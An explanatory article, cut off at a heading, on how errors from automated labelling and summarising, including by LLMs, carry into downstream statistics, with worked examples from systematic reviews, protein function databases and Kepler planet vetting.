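# How errors in automated classification and summarisation reach later analysis when people check less

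## How a labelling or summarising error becomes a wrong result

Automated classification uses software to sort items into categories, such as whether an abstract reports a clinical trial, or whether a dip in a star's light comes from a planet or from the instrument. Automated summarisation uses software to shorten a long text. Neither is new; programs have assigned functions to proteins for decades, and epidemiologists have counted cases with imperfect tests for even longer. Recently, large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that can label, extract and summarise written material on instruction, have made this work cheaper to do with ordinary prose. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, describes the change as going from a few hundred hand-coded documents to a million. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating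 Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, report that an LLM labels possible policy violations at Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, about fifteen times faster than a human-only workflow did, at less than a tenth of the cost.

A downstream analysis is any later use of the software's output, such as counting the labels, running a statistical test on them, pooling the selected studies into one estimate, or treating a patient based on a summary. The people who do this usually treat the output as if a careful person had produced it. Software and careful people both make mistakes, and the effect of a mistake on the final result depends on which items it affects and whether anyone can still see it.

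### Three routes

Software can distort a later result by discarding an item, mislabelling it, or changing what readers see about it.

When a program screens search results and drops a study that belonged in the review, the result is missing data. This error is called a false exclusion, and it is hard to notice because nobody later sees the study and nothing in the remaining data looks wrong. Dunn and Beltran (2026), in *Beyond survivorship bias*, describe the same problem in drug discovery, where chemists set aside compounds that look dangerous before anybody runs a definitive safety test on them. A safety model trained on the archive therefore learns only from the compounds that were kept. Statisticians can often repair missing data by giving extra weight to the observed items that resemble the missing ones. Dunn and Beltran write that this repair requires a record of the variables that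 drove the selection, no remaining link between selection and outcome once the analyst accounts for those variables, and some chance for every kind of item to end up in the data. A rule that always discards the same kind of item, such as a fixed cut-off in software, breaks the last condition, and reweighting then can't recover what nobody measured. The remedy is to have somebody read a random sample of the discarded items.

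A wrong label is a measurement error. The item stays in the dataset with a false value, and anyone who doubts the value can check it against the source. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) distinguishes random error, which varies unpredictably, from systematic error, which pushes in a consistent direction. It reports a simulated regression of students' performance on how specific their goals were, with a true slope of 0.50. Adding one point to every goal score made every score wrong but left the estimated slope at 0.49. Random noise in the scores cut the slope to 0.29, about two fifths below its true value, even though the errors cancelled out on average. The uniform shift would still distort an analysis of the average score. Errors can also spread when one database copies a label from another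 and a third copies it from there.

An error in a summary changes what the reader learns about the source. If a trial found that a drug lowered blood pressure in men over sixty after twelve weeks, a summary saying only that the drug lowers blood pressure is an overgeneralisation, because it states the finding more broadly than the source does. A doctor who reads only the summary may apply the finding to a woman of thirty, even though no study is missing and no value in the data is false. Summaries can also leave things out, which filters the content of a single document. This route is the hardest to quantify because a summary has no fixed list of categories to score against, so someone has to break it into separate claims and check each one.

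Real pipelines combine labelling, summarising and extraction. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) treats summaries and extracted passages as measurements, just like labels, and describes workflows in which an LLM extracts a passage, judges whether it is relevant, then scores it. Each stage adds its own instability to any already in its input.

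### How much people check

Human review means a person checking an automated output against its source, for every item or for a sample. Its strictness varies widely, and the most explicit rules are in the field of systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the research on one question. The strictest version needs no software. Booth's teaching slides, *Study Selection*, quote the handbook of Cochrane, the international network that publishes reviews of medical evidence. The handbook requires two people working independently to make the final decision on each study from its full text. Ideally two people also screen the titles and abstracts, but one is acceptable for that first pass.

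Two readers miss fewer relevant studies than one. If each misses 5% of them and their errors are independent, both miss only 0.25%. The true figure is higher because errors cluster on badly written abstracts. Still, every disagreement between the readers identifies an item worth checking a third time.

Replacing one of the two human readers with software roughly halves the labour. The person and the program each read everything, and a person settles the disagreements. How safe this is depends on whether the person and the program make different mistakes, which nobody can know without checking.

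At the next step down, the software acts before people do. Cochrane's Screen4Me service matches search results against trials it already has on record, uses machine learning to remove records that are very obviously not randomised trials, and passes the rest to volunteers. Cochrane expects this to reduce the number of records by 50 to 70%. The volunteers can catch a record that the software wrongly kept, but not one that it wrongly removed, because they never see it. Where the software drafts a label or summary for a person to approve, the person sees every item but may approve an output that their own unaided check would have shown to be wrong, a tendency known as automation bias.

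An audit sample is weaker still. People check a random sample of automated outputs to estimate the error rate of the rest. Booth lists a version for human screening, in which one person reads everything and a second reads a random 10 or 20%. At Pinterest, the LLM must first match the majority vote of three human labels to within a set tolerance, and after launch the team keeps checking it on random subsamples. An audit corrects only the errors in the sample, and its estimate of the error rate in the rest is useful only if somebody acts on it.

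At the bottom there is no review, and the output goes straight into the analysis.

Cochrane's *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*, issued jointly with three other review organisations, requires people to use AI "with human oversight" and to report fully any use in which it makes or suggests judgements. This is a sensible minimum, but almost all the levels above except the last would count as "human oversight" if the phrase were read loosely, and those levels catch quite different errors.

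### Ten thousand records

Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of relevant items that a yes-or-no classifier marks as relevant. Specificity is the share of irrelevant items that it marks as irrelevant. Precision is the share of items marked relevant that are relevant. Prevalence is the share of items in the whole collection that are relevant.

Take 10,000 records, of which 100 are relevant, and a system with a sensitivity and a specificity of 95% each.

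| | Truly relevant | Truly irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Marked irrelevant | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The system finds 95 of the 100 relevant records, but it also wrongly keeps 495 (5%) of the 9,900 irrelevant ones. Only 95 of the 590 records it keeps are relevant, a precision of 16%. An analyst who counts the marked records gets an apparent prevalence of 5.9%, when the true prevalence is 1%.

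The 16% precision is low almost entirely because relevant records are rare. If half the records in the collection were relevant, the same system's precision would be 95%. For rarer categories, precision is even lower. Dobi and colleagues point out that when one item in a thousand breaks a policy, a false positive rate of just 0.1% makes about half of the flagged items wrong. They therefore tune their instructions to the LLM mainly to keep false positives down, and accept some loss of sensitivity.

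That is the right choice for a count, but it could be the wrong one for a filter. If people read the 590 kept records, they will throw out the 495 bad ones, though the work is tedious. The lasting harm comes from the 5 false exclusions. These sit among 9,410 discards, about one in 1,900. An audit sample of 200 discards would contain none of them roughly nine times in ten, so a clean result is weak evidence that the filter lost nothing.

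The count, unlike the lost records, can be put right on paper. The apparent prevalence has two parts, the relevant items that the system catches and the irrelevant items that it wrongly marks:

apparent prevalence = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence)

Solving for the true prevalence gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true prevalence = (apparent prevalence + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

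For the 10,000 records, that is (0.059 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.009 ÷ 0.90, which gives the true rate of 0.01, or 1%. The correction fixes the total but doesn't identify the 495 wrong records or change any individual label.

Correcting a result for classification errors also requires the error rates, which have to be estimated from items whose true status is known. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV on a rapid test, an apparent prevalence of 5.3%. In an earlier validation study against a laboratory standard, the rapid test detected 208 of 221 true infections (94.1% sensitivity) and correctly cleared 31 of 32 uninfected people (96.9% specificity). Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated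 prevalence to 2.4%.

The correction removes more than half of the apparent infections, but it uses a specificity estimated from only 32 people, one of whom got a wrong result. Edwards and colleagues include this uncertainty in the standard error of the corrected figure, which is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the figure itself. About four fifths of the variance comes from the uncertainty in the specificity. The uncorrected 5.3% looked much more precise only because its margin of error left out the test's mistakes.

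The correction also becomes unstable when its divisor, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is close to 0, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes for LLMs that grade other models' answers. Dividing by 0.9 increases the sampling error by a ninth, while dividing by 0.2 multiplies it by five. The divisor is 1 for a perfect system and 0 for one that flags relevant and irrelevant items as relevant at the same rate. At 0, the labels carry no information about prevalence and the correction can't be calculated.

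Error rates measured on one kind of data may not hold on another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrected for the errors of an automated judge that had sorted 65,704 pairs of items from different peer reviewers into similar and not similar. The judge's sensitivity (87.1%) and specificity (96.8%) were measured on 164 pairs built around AI-written reviews, none of which paired two human reviewers. The study also applied these rates to human pairs, which it called "a plausible but untested assumption". Most users of this correction have to make a similar assumption, but few state it.

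### Comparing two groups

Most research compares things, and a common hope is that errors will cancel in the comparison. Sometimes they partly do.

Suppose that 30% of one group and 20% of another truly have some feature, and that the system has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% in both. In the first group it correctly marks 27% as having the feature and wrongly marks 7%, for a total of 34%. In the second it correctly marks 18% and wrongly marks 8%, for a total of 26%. The true difference of 10 points therefore appears as 8 points. Each apparent proportion is the true proportion multiplied by a factor of (sensitivity + specificity − 1), here 0.8, plus a constant of 1 − specificity, here 0.1. When both groups have the same error rates, the constant cancels in the subtraction, so the apparent difference is the true difference multiplied by that factor, whatever the two proportions are.

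Ratios behave differently, because the added constant does not cancel. In a worked example in *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies*, an event happens to 10% of people exposed to a risk and 5% of the rest, a relative risk of 2. Even with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the relative risk appears as 1.46. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) re-examines a trial of sildenafil (Viagra) that used a questionnaire score to decide who had normal function after twelve weeks. The score had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 88%, and it classed 48% of the men on the drug and 14% of those on placebo as normal. Correcting for these errors changes the figures to 43% and 2%. The gap widens from 34 points to 41, but the ratio rises from about 3.5 to almost 19, because most of the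 apparent successes on placebo were probably false positives.

In Cappelleri and Chambers's second example, the published sensitivity was 74%, but the questionnaire had classed 76% of the men on the drug as improved, so the correction gave a negative number of men who had not improved. They raised the sensitivity to 76% to remove the impossible count, which gave a corrected response rate of 99.8%. A result like that is best read as a sign that the error rates came from the wrong population.

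Shrinkage understates real effects and makes them harder to detect, but researchers can plan for it. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* describes a trial that used software to find records of conversations about patients' goals of care. The trial's planners calculated that 2,512 patients would let them detect a difference of 5.4 points if every label were right. If sensitivity and specificity were both 80%, the smallest detectable difference would be larger but still under 10 points.

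Differential error, whose rate differs between the groups being compared or varies with another variable in the analysis, is much more serious because it can create a difference where none exists. For example, two groups might both have a true rate of 20%, and the system's sensitivity might be 90% in both. But its false positive rate is 5% in the first group and 15% in the second, perhaps because the second group writes in a style that the software handles badly. The measured rates are then 18% + 4% = 22% in the first group and 18% + 12% = 30% in the second.

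That gap is 8 points, the same size as the shrunken but real gap in the earlier example, and the labels alone don't distinguish the two situations. An analyst who tries to correct the error by pooling equal numbers of items from both groups will estimate an average specificity of 90%. With that figure, the Rogan-Gladen formula turns 22% and 30% into 15% and 25%, which widens the false gap to 10 points. Edwards and colleagues advise applying the formula within each group, using error rates measured in that group. This brings both estimates back to 20%, but it requires checking enough items by hand in every group being compared.

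The direction of the resulting error depends on which group the system classifies more accurately. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* reports simulations in which the estimated effect of vaccination was almost exactly right when the test gave no false positives and caught the same share of cases in vaccinated and unvaccinated people. When the test caught 97.5% of cases among the vaccinated and 92.5% among the unvaccinated, the median odds ratio estimate was 9% too high. When the two rates were swapped, it was 4% too low.

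### Why more data and good accuracy do not help

A confidence interval measures how much an estimate would vary between repeated samples, but it does not account for errors in the labels. In the example with two identical groups, 100 items per group would give a difference of 8 points with a 95% interval from about −4 to 20. This includes the true value of zero, so a sensible analyst would not conclude that the groups differ. With 1,000 items per group, the interval runs from about 4 to 12. With 100,000, it runs from 7.6 to 8.4, which would make the analyst very confident of a difference that does not exist. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* states that systematic errors "would be present even in an infinitely large study".

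The same thing happens when data are missing. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared surveys of first-dose COVID-19 vaccination with official counts. A survey run through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week and by May 2021 overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, with a margin of error too small to see on the chart. It was no more accurate for estimating uptake than a simple random sample of ten people. The interval from a carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey's error came from who answered, not from mislabelling by software, and a filter that drops items unevenly causes the same problem. Cheap labelling encourages researchers to use very large samples like this one, where bias makes up nearly all of the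 error and the reported interval doesn't account for it.

Average accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is a poor guide to how labelling errors affect a result. It is 95% for the 10,000 records, but a program that marked every record irrelevant would score 99% without finding any of the relevant ones.

High accuracy doesn't show where the errors fall. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patient records in which a new antibiotic raised the odds of a side effect, with a true effect of 1.0 on the scale of their regression. One simulated annotator flipped 15% of labels at random, making it 85% accurate, and the estimated effect was 0.62. A second was 93.6% accurate but missed a quarter of the side effects among patients on the new drug and only 1% among the others. The estimate fell to 0.37, which makes the drug look much safer than it is. A third was 93.8%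 accurate but missed side effects mostly in the comparison group, and the estimate was 1.43. Anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked the third annotator, although the first, which was the least accurate, gave the estimate closest to the true effect.

The annotators above are hypothetical. In a real case, Farahat used a small model, with 7 billion parameters, to label 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements as remote or not, then estimated how much more the remote jobs paid. About 95% of the advertisements that the model marked as remote really were, going by their text. A researcher who made the usual check, on a sample of the marked advertisements, would therefore have found few errors. But the model missed 55% of the jobs that employers listed as remote, and those jobs paid about 8% more than the ones it caught. It recognised remote work when it appeared at the top of a short advertisement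 but overlooked it when it appeared only once in a long one, and long advertisements tend to be for better-paid jobs. The estimated pay premium was about 9%, against roughly 15% after correction with human-checked labels.

Farahat also tested which feature of the errors caused the bias. Scattering the same number of misses at random among the remote jobs removed about two thirds of the bias, while eliminating the false positives removed none. Farahat then drew 200 new samples of the same size from the data, and the usual 95% interval contained the true coefficient in none of them.

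To find misses like these, somebody has to read the advertisements that the model left unmarked. These make up more than nine in ten of the total, and the model was right not to mark most of them. By Farahat's count, a simple random sample of 250 advertisements would contain about 18 such misses.

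## Protein databases: functions assigned by computer and copied onward

Most of the proteins in public databases have never been studied in a laboratory. A machine reads an organism's DNA, and software finds the genes and translates each into a protein's amino acid sequence. The database entry then needs a description of what the protein does. Many proteins are enzymes, which speed up chemical reactions. Enzyme functions have standard four-part codes, called Enzyme Commission (EC) numbers, which go from the general type of reaction to the specific one. Alcohol dehydrogenase, for example, is EC 1.1.1.1. Assigning an EC number is a classification task with thousands of categories.

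Software usually assigns a function to a new protein by finding a similar sequence in the database and copying its stated function. This often works, because similar proteins usually share an ancestor and often still do the same job. But new enzymes also evolve when a gene is duplicated and one copy changes until its enzyme catalyses a different reaction. Biologists call the resulting pair paralogs, and sometimes a difference of only a few amino acids gives them different functions. Once the new entry is in the database, later searches may copy its function to other proteins, whether or not it is correct.

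### Curated and automatic entries

The most widely used protein database, UniProtKB, has two sections. In Swiss-Prot, expert curators write each entry after evaluating the evidence in the scientific literature. In TrEMBL, which dates from 1996, software fills in the entries that curators have not reviewed. Swiss-Prot had 573,661 entries in June 2025, according to *The PROSITE database for protein families, domains, and sites*. The whole database had about 246 million, according to Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2024) in *UniProt*, so curators had reviewed roughly one entry in 430.

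Curation fell behind because a well-supported entry needs an experiment, a paper reporting it, and someone with time to read that paper. Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009) noted in *Annotation Error in Public Databases* that even the fastest laboratory methods handled a few thousand genes or proteins at a time, while sequencing projects were adding millions. They also pointed out that Swiss-Prot over-represents the proteins scientists know most about, which is part of the reason its labels are good.

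TrEMBL now uses more careful methods than searching for the nearest match. One system, UniRule, sorts proteins into families and transfers experimentally verified functions to the unstudied members. Another recently gained 9,141 rules, which produced almost 120 million predictions, about 13,000 per rule. One bad rule can therefore produce thousands of wrong predictions, although correcting the rule should correct them all. Bateman and colleagues also report that ProtNLM, a Google language model that works from amino acid sequences, has named more than 28 million proteins that UniProt previously listed as "uncharacterized". UniProt's curators are now testing LLMs to write first-pass summaries of papers, which would add the risks of machine summaries to those of copied labels.

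UniProt has since shrunk. It moved 125.9 million entries to an archive in 2025 and marked another 58.8 million for removal in 2026 (Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder, 2026, *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome*). About 141 million were to stay, including all of Swiss-Prot. UniProt mainly aimed to cut redundancy and speed up searches. Removing near-duplicates leaves fewer copies of a wrong label, but it doesn't identify which labels are wrong.

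### How errors percolate

Gilks, Audit and colleagues published a probabilistic model of this copying in 2002, and later extended it to databases arranged in a hierarchy. They described how errors percolate through a database as a mistaken label is copied from one entry to the next, forming a chain of misannotation. A copied label can be wrong because the source label was wrong, or because the source label was right but the new protein has a different function.

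Suppose that labels are copied along a single chain, starting from one established by experiment, and that each copy goes wrong 5% of the time. Suppose also that nobody corrects anything and that a second mistake never happens to restore the right label. After one copy, 95% of labels are right. This falls to about 90% after two copies (0.95 × 0.95), 77% after five (0.95⁵) and 60% after ten. Someone who checked only whether each copy was right given the source protein's label would keep reporting 95% accuracy. The decline shows up only when somebody compares the labels with experiments.

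A database contains chains of many lengths, so a simple model of its growth can show how errors build up. The model starts with 1,000 correct entries, and each new entry copies an existing one picked at random, with the same 5% error. The probability that a new entry is right is 0.95 times the current share of correct entries. Each tenfold increase in size multiplies that share by about 0.89, so it falls to 89% at 10,000 entries, 79% at 100,000 and 71% at a million. If every new entry copied one of the original 1,000 instead, the share would level off at 95%. Most of the errors therefore come from copying copies. A system like UniRule, which transfers only verified functions, avoids those errors, but it can still put a protein in the wrong family.

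Real copying errors are spread much less evenly than this. They depend on how many other proteins resemble the original one, and on whether an early mistake happened to be in an entry that later searches would find.

### Checking 7,255 labels

To measure the result directly, Schnoes and colleagues took 37 enzyme families in which experiments had already identified the amino acids that catalyse the reaction. The families belonged to six superfamilies, groups of related enzymes that share some chemistry but carry out different reactions. The team then collected 7,255 sequences that four databases had assigned to one of the 37 functions. The databases were Swiss-Prot, TrEMBL, NR (the large protein collection of the American archive GenBank) and KEGG (a Japanese database of metabolic pathways).

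A label counted as wrong if its sequence failed any of four tests. The sequence had to match the known patterns of its superfamily, match those of its family, contain the amino acids required for the reaction, and score above a similarity cutoff set for that family.

In Swiss-Prot, the error rate was close to 0% for most families. In the three automatic databases, the average error rate ranged from about 5% in the best superfamily to 63% in the worst. In ten of the 37 families, more than 80% of the labels were wrong in at least one database. Error rates could differ widely even within a superfamily. In NR, every label for fuconate dehydratase was right, but 90% of those for mandelate racemase, which belongs to the same superfamily, were wrong. Neither a family's size nor the diversity of its sequences predicted its error rate, so users had no easy way to guess which labels to distrust.

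In NR, 85% of the errors were labels more specific than the evidence allowed, where the protein belonged to the superfamily but not clearly to the family named. One sequence labelled "mandelate racemase" fitted fuconate dehydratase much better and had all the amino acids that fuconate dehydratase needs. Eleven very similar sequences had the same wrong label, which suggests that the label was copied. Almost none of the sequences deposited in 1993 had a wrong label, compared with about 40% of those deposited in 2005.

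These error rates are high, and the method behind them holds up fairly well. Later experiments on 27 of the proteins agreed with the team's verdict in 26 cases. Looser cutoffs lowered the error rates somewhat, but most of the labels that had failed still failed. The study can't give an error rate for whole databases, because proteins in superfamilies full of look-alikes are harder to label than most. It also checked only existing labels, so it measured their precision and did not count enzymes that never received their proper label.

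A later laboratory study suggests that the problem continued after 2005. *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* (2021) reports tests of 122 sequences from a single enzyme class, EC 1.1.3.15, which found four other activities among them. The researchers extended the result by sequence similarity and inferred that at least 78% of the class might be mislabelled. This figure covers one poorly studied class, so it is a poor guide to the average error rate.

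### Machine learning on the unknown proteins of *E. coli*

A function can be copied only from a similar protein whose function is known, and many proteins have no such match. Even in *Escherichia coli*, one of the most studied organisms in biology, about a quarter of the proteins have no precise function assigned. In *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) tried to fill this gap with DeepECtransformer, a neural network that predicts EC numbers from amino acid sequences. They trained it on a dataset of 22 million enzymes, mostly from TrEMBL. On about two million enzymes held back for testing, its precision was 97% and its sensitivity 95%. But the test labels came from the same databases as the training labels, so these figures measure agreement with existing labels, including any that are wrong.

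They then ran the model on 1,569 poorly understood *E. coli* proteins, and it predicted EC numbers for 464. From a shortlist suitable for laboratory work, the team picked three of these at random, one for each of three types of reaction, and all three showed the predicted activity in the test tube. The team wrote that predictions need experimental confirmation and offered them as candidates for review. KAIST, the South Korean university where most of the team worked, was less careful and announced that the model had been used to "discover 464 enzymes".

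Three successes out of three is weak evidence, because even if only 37% of the predictions had been right, three random tests would all have succeeded about one time in twenty.

de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, went through 453 of the predictions one at a time, using the literature, several databases and the position of each gene in the genome.

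| Verdict on the prediction | Number |
|---|---|
| Right, but already in UniProt | 136 |
| Right, but less precise than the UniProt entry | 27 |
| Right, and missing from UniProt | 3 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
| Contradicted by published evidence | 119 |
| Implausible repeat of the same EC number | 126 |
| Total | 453 |

Overall, 37% of the predictions were right and 54% were wrong. Excluding the 163 that added nothing to UniProt, 245 of the remaining 290 (84%) were wrong and three were right. Many of the correct answers were in the training data. UniProt listed the identical EC number in 121 cases, and 87% of those were already in the version from which Kim and colleagues built their training set.

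Some of the mistakes would have been obvious to a microbiologist. The model labelled the protein YjhQ a mycothiol synthase, but *E. coli* doesn't make mycothiol and lacks the other enzymes of that pathway. It assigned another protein, YrhB, a function that a different enzyme is known to perform. If YrhB performed it too, bacteria without that enzyme would still have the function, but they don't. The model's only input was the amino acid sequence, which doesn't contain these facts.

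The repeats have a different explanation. The model labelled twelve proteins as histidine kinases, a common type of bacterial sensor, but none of them resembles one, and experiments have shown that eight have other functions. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues think that the model defaults to frequent training labels when the sequence contains too little information to distinguish one function from another. They also estimated how much each amino acid influenced a prediction. Correct predictions depended heavily on a few positions, often ones known to matter for the reaction. In incorrect predictions, no position stood out, which might be a useful warning sign.

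Another 42 errors were confusions between paralogs, including one prediction that had passed a laboratory test. YciO is a relative of TsaC, an enzyme that helps to modify the molecules with which cells build proteins. Kim and colleagues predicted that YciO does the same job, and measured an activity higher than earlier figures for the equivalent enzyme from another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*. But experiments in living cells had already shown that YciO can't stand in for TsaC. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues found that the measured activity was more than 10,000 times weaker than that of *E. coli*'s own TsaC, which a trace of ancestral activity would explain. They judged one of the other two tested predictions correct and the other uncertain. The model's confidence score was 0.91 for the wrong prediction about YciO and about 0.6 for each of the others.

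The 54% error rate is for proteins that decades of work on *E. coli* had left unexplained. These are much harder than a random draw from TrEMBL, so the figure does not describe the model's performance on enzymes in general. Kim and colleagues also showed that the model could be useful for more familiar enzymes. UniProt listed an algal enzyme as a lactate dehydrogenase, but the model predicted malate dehydrogenase, and their experiments confirmed the prediction. The mistake was to assume that a score on familiar enzymes would hold for unfamiliar ones. The underlying reason is that a supervised model can only choose from the labels it already has. Thomas (2025), in *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored*, quotes an early version of the critique on this point: "supervised ML-models cannot be used to predict the function of true unknowns".

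The errors came to light largely by luck. Thomas says one of the three proteins that Kim and colleagues tested happened to be one de Crécy-Lagard had studied more than a decade earlier. If they had tested a different protein instead, years might have passed before anyone checked the list. De Crécy-Lagard contacted the authors and the journal, *Nature Communications*, and her team's rebuttal was rejected several times, according to the interview *Risks and Limitations of AI in the Life Sciences* (2026). A different journal eventually published it.

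Kim and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. *Enzyme functional classification using artificial intelligence*, a review from the same research group (Kim, Ji and colleagues, 2025), says that AI has made this kind of classification "more scalable and accurate than ever before". That may well be true of enzymes with known relatives, but that is not the question in dispute.

### Recording where a label came from

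One remedy is to attach the evidence to each label. Schnoes and colleagues recommended evidence codes, short machine-readable tags that distinguish experimental results from software predictions. The Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do, already had them. A researcher can retrieve only proteins with the code "Inferred from Direct Assay". UniProt now links each piece of information to a publication, a transfer rule or an algorithm, as *Exploring protein glycosylation across GlyGen, UniProtKB, and related knowledgebases for data integration* (2026) describes.

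Tags also help show how far a label has spread from its experimental evidence. Goudey, Geard and colleagues (2022), in *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network*, compared each of 10.6 million bacterial proteins with EC numbers to the nearest protein whose tag showed experimental support for the same function. For 19% of them, about two million, the two sequences were less than 35% identical. Those labels may still be right, but they are worth rechecking.

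A tag helps only if it is copied along with the label, and much of the information is lost. Goudey and colleagues found that 73% of 123 million bacterial records in GenBank had structured information about where their labels came from. About a tenth of those pointed to source records that GenBank had since removed or merged. Labelling software often calculates a confidence score, but databases rarely store it, so the next program to copy the label treats a guess and a near-certainty alike.

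A tag also does not carry corrections forward. GenBank is an archive, and only the person who submitted a record can change its labels. When Schnoes and colleagues rechecked a random 111 of the wrong labels they had found in NR, three had been corrected. Goudey and colleagues give a more trivial example, the misspelling "Putaitve" for "Putative", which earlier researchers had traced through 99 protein records. Curators fixed many of the early entries, but 83 records in GenBank still had it in 2022. Wrong functions are harder to search for than misspellings because they look like correct ones.

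An evidence tag can be accurate even when the function label is misleading. The test on YciO detected a real reaction, so a tag for experimental evidence would have been accurate, but it would not have shown whether the protein does that job in a living cell. Swiss-Prot's human review also makes mistakes. Schnoes and colleagues found a soybean protein that it listed as one enzyme after a published experiment had shown it to be another.

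### Analyses that use the labels

Biologists use EC numbers to build metabolic models, which list the reactions an organism can carry out and predict what it can grow on or produce. Kim and colleagues name this as a use for their predictions. A false label adds a reaction the organism doesn't have, and a missing label leaves a gap in a pathway. Kim and colleagues also ran their prediction model on 128 million sequences from 70,600 genomes. They found 7.7 million candidate proteins for 271 reactions that had no known protein in a major enzyme database, and a wrong label among these candidates would look like a discovery.

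More cautious labels would help, and Schnoes and colleagues recommend naming only the superfamily when the evidence supports nothing more specific. But the next program has to process those labels correctly. An incomplete EC number such as 2.7.1.- means that the exact reaction is unknown. *ENZYMAP* (2014) describes an earlier finding that KEGG had matched genes with incomplete numbers to reactions with the same incomplete number, as if the missing digit meant that any of those reactions applied. KEGG assigned incorrect reactions to 58 of 135 such genes in *E. coli*.

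Comparisons between groups of proteins are subject to differential error, since almost no labels are wrong in some families and almost all are wrong in others. Missing labels have the same effect. Bateman and colleagues report that about 17% of curated proteins have an annotated metal-binding site, against 3% of unreviewed ones, and they treat the gap as a sign that the unreviewed entries are missing sites. Comparing a well-studied organism with an obscure one on this feature would partly measure how much attention curators had paid to each.

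A record can also name the wrong species or contain errors in its sequence, which may include DNA from a contaminated sample. Goudey and colleagues list studies in which such errors led researchers to identify the wrong pathogen or wrongly conclude that genes had moved between species.

Researchers also train new predictors on these labels. Kim and colleagues took their training labels from the April 2018 release of UniProtKB. They removed very long sequences, duplicates, incomplete EC numbers and any EC number with fewer than 100 examples, but did not filter by the evidence behind a label. The 100-example minimum could therefore keep a wrong label that software had copied a hundred times and remove a correct one that rested on a handful of experiments. If a curator has corrected an entry since that release, the model will still reflect the old version until someone retrains it.

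## Kepler's planet catalogue: removing human vetting and measuring the errors

NASA launched the Kepler space telescope in 2009 to find out how common Earth-sized planets are around stars like the Sun. It recorded the brightness of about 200,000 stars in one patch of sky roughly every half hour for four years. If a planet's orbit takes it between its star and the telescope, the star dims slightly at each pass, called a transit. An Earth-sized planet dims a Sun-sized star by less than 0.01%.

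Software searched these recordings for dips that repeat at regular intervals, and somebody had to decide which of the thousands of signals were planet candidates. Some signals come from pairs of stars that eclipse each other. Others are false alarms, caused by the instrument or by changes in the star itself. False alarms were most common among signals that suggested an orbit like Earth's, which NASA most wanted to study. The telescope took 372 days to go round the Sun and rolled four times in each orbit to keep its solar panels in sunlight, so each star returned to the same detector about once a year. Some detectors had drifting electrical noise, which produced dips about a year apart. The search also accepted signals with only three dips, and over four years three unrelated glitches, such as cosmic rays hitting the detector, could happen to be evenly spaced.

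### Vetting by people

For the earlier catalogues, professional astronomers made most of these decisions by looking at plots. In *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler V* (2015), two people screened each object, as in systematic reviews, and at least one more examined it if they disagreed. The next catalogue, *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler VI* (Mullally, Coughlin and colleagues, 2015), started from 16,285 signals. Simple rules removed about half, and at least two people looked at each of the remaining 7,959. They treated every signal as "innocent until proven guilty", because a false alarm harms science much less than a missed planet.

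That is a good policy for choosing what to observe next, because another telescope may expose the false alarms. For counting planets, consistent vetting matters more. Coughlin, Mullally and colleagues (2015), in *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VII*, write that trained vetters did not always agree, and that one person might judge the same signal differently depending on the time of day, their mood or what they had just looked at. The teams also had not examined every signal or held all of them to the same standard.

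To correct a count for missed planets, an astronomer needs to know how often vetters reject real planets of each size and orbit. Measuring this for human vetters requires giving them a very large number of test signals. *Searching the Entirety of Kepler Data. I* (2020) describes an independent search that combined automated tests with a final check by eye. The automated tests passed 45,676 of 48,610 simulated planets (94%). These were too many to check by eye, so the team checked a random 1,000, without knowing which signals were simulated planets, and rejected 15. This gives a decent estimate of the average rejection rate, but 15 rejections are too few to show how the rate changes with a planet's size and orbit.

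Coughlin and colleagues therefore automated every decision, ranking uniformity above "the absolute correctness of individual objects". If a program always rejects a quarter of the planets of some kind, astronomers can measure that rate and correct their count by dividing it by 0.75. They can't correct a count made by human vetters whose error rate is unknown, even if those vetters are more accurate. This argument for automation is strong for counting planets but weak for deciding whether one particular planet exists.

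The 2015 catalogue was vetted uniformly, but a flawed new test in the search software removed many valid signals from long orbits before the vetting program could assess them. Coughlin and colleagues warned readers to take care when using the catalogue to calculate how common planets are.

### The Robovetter

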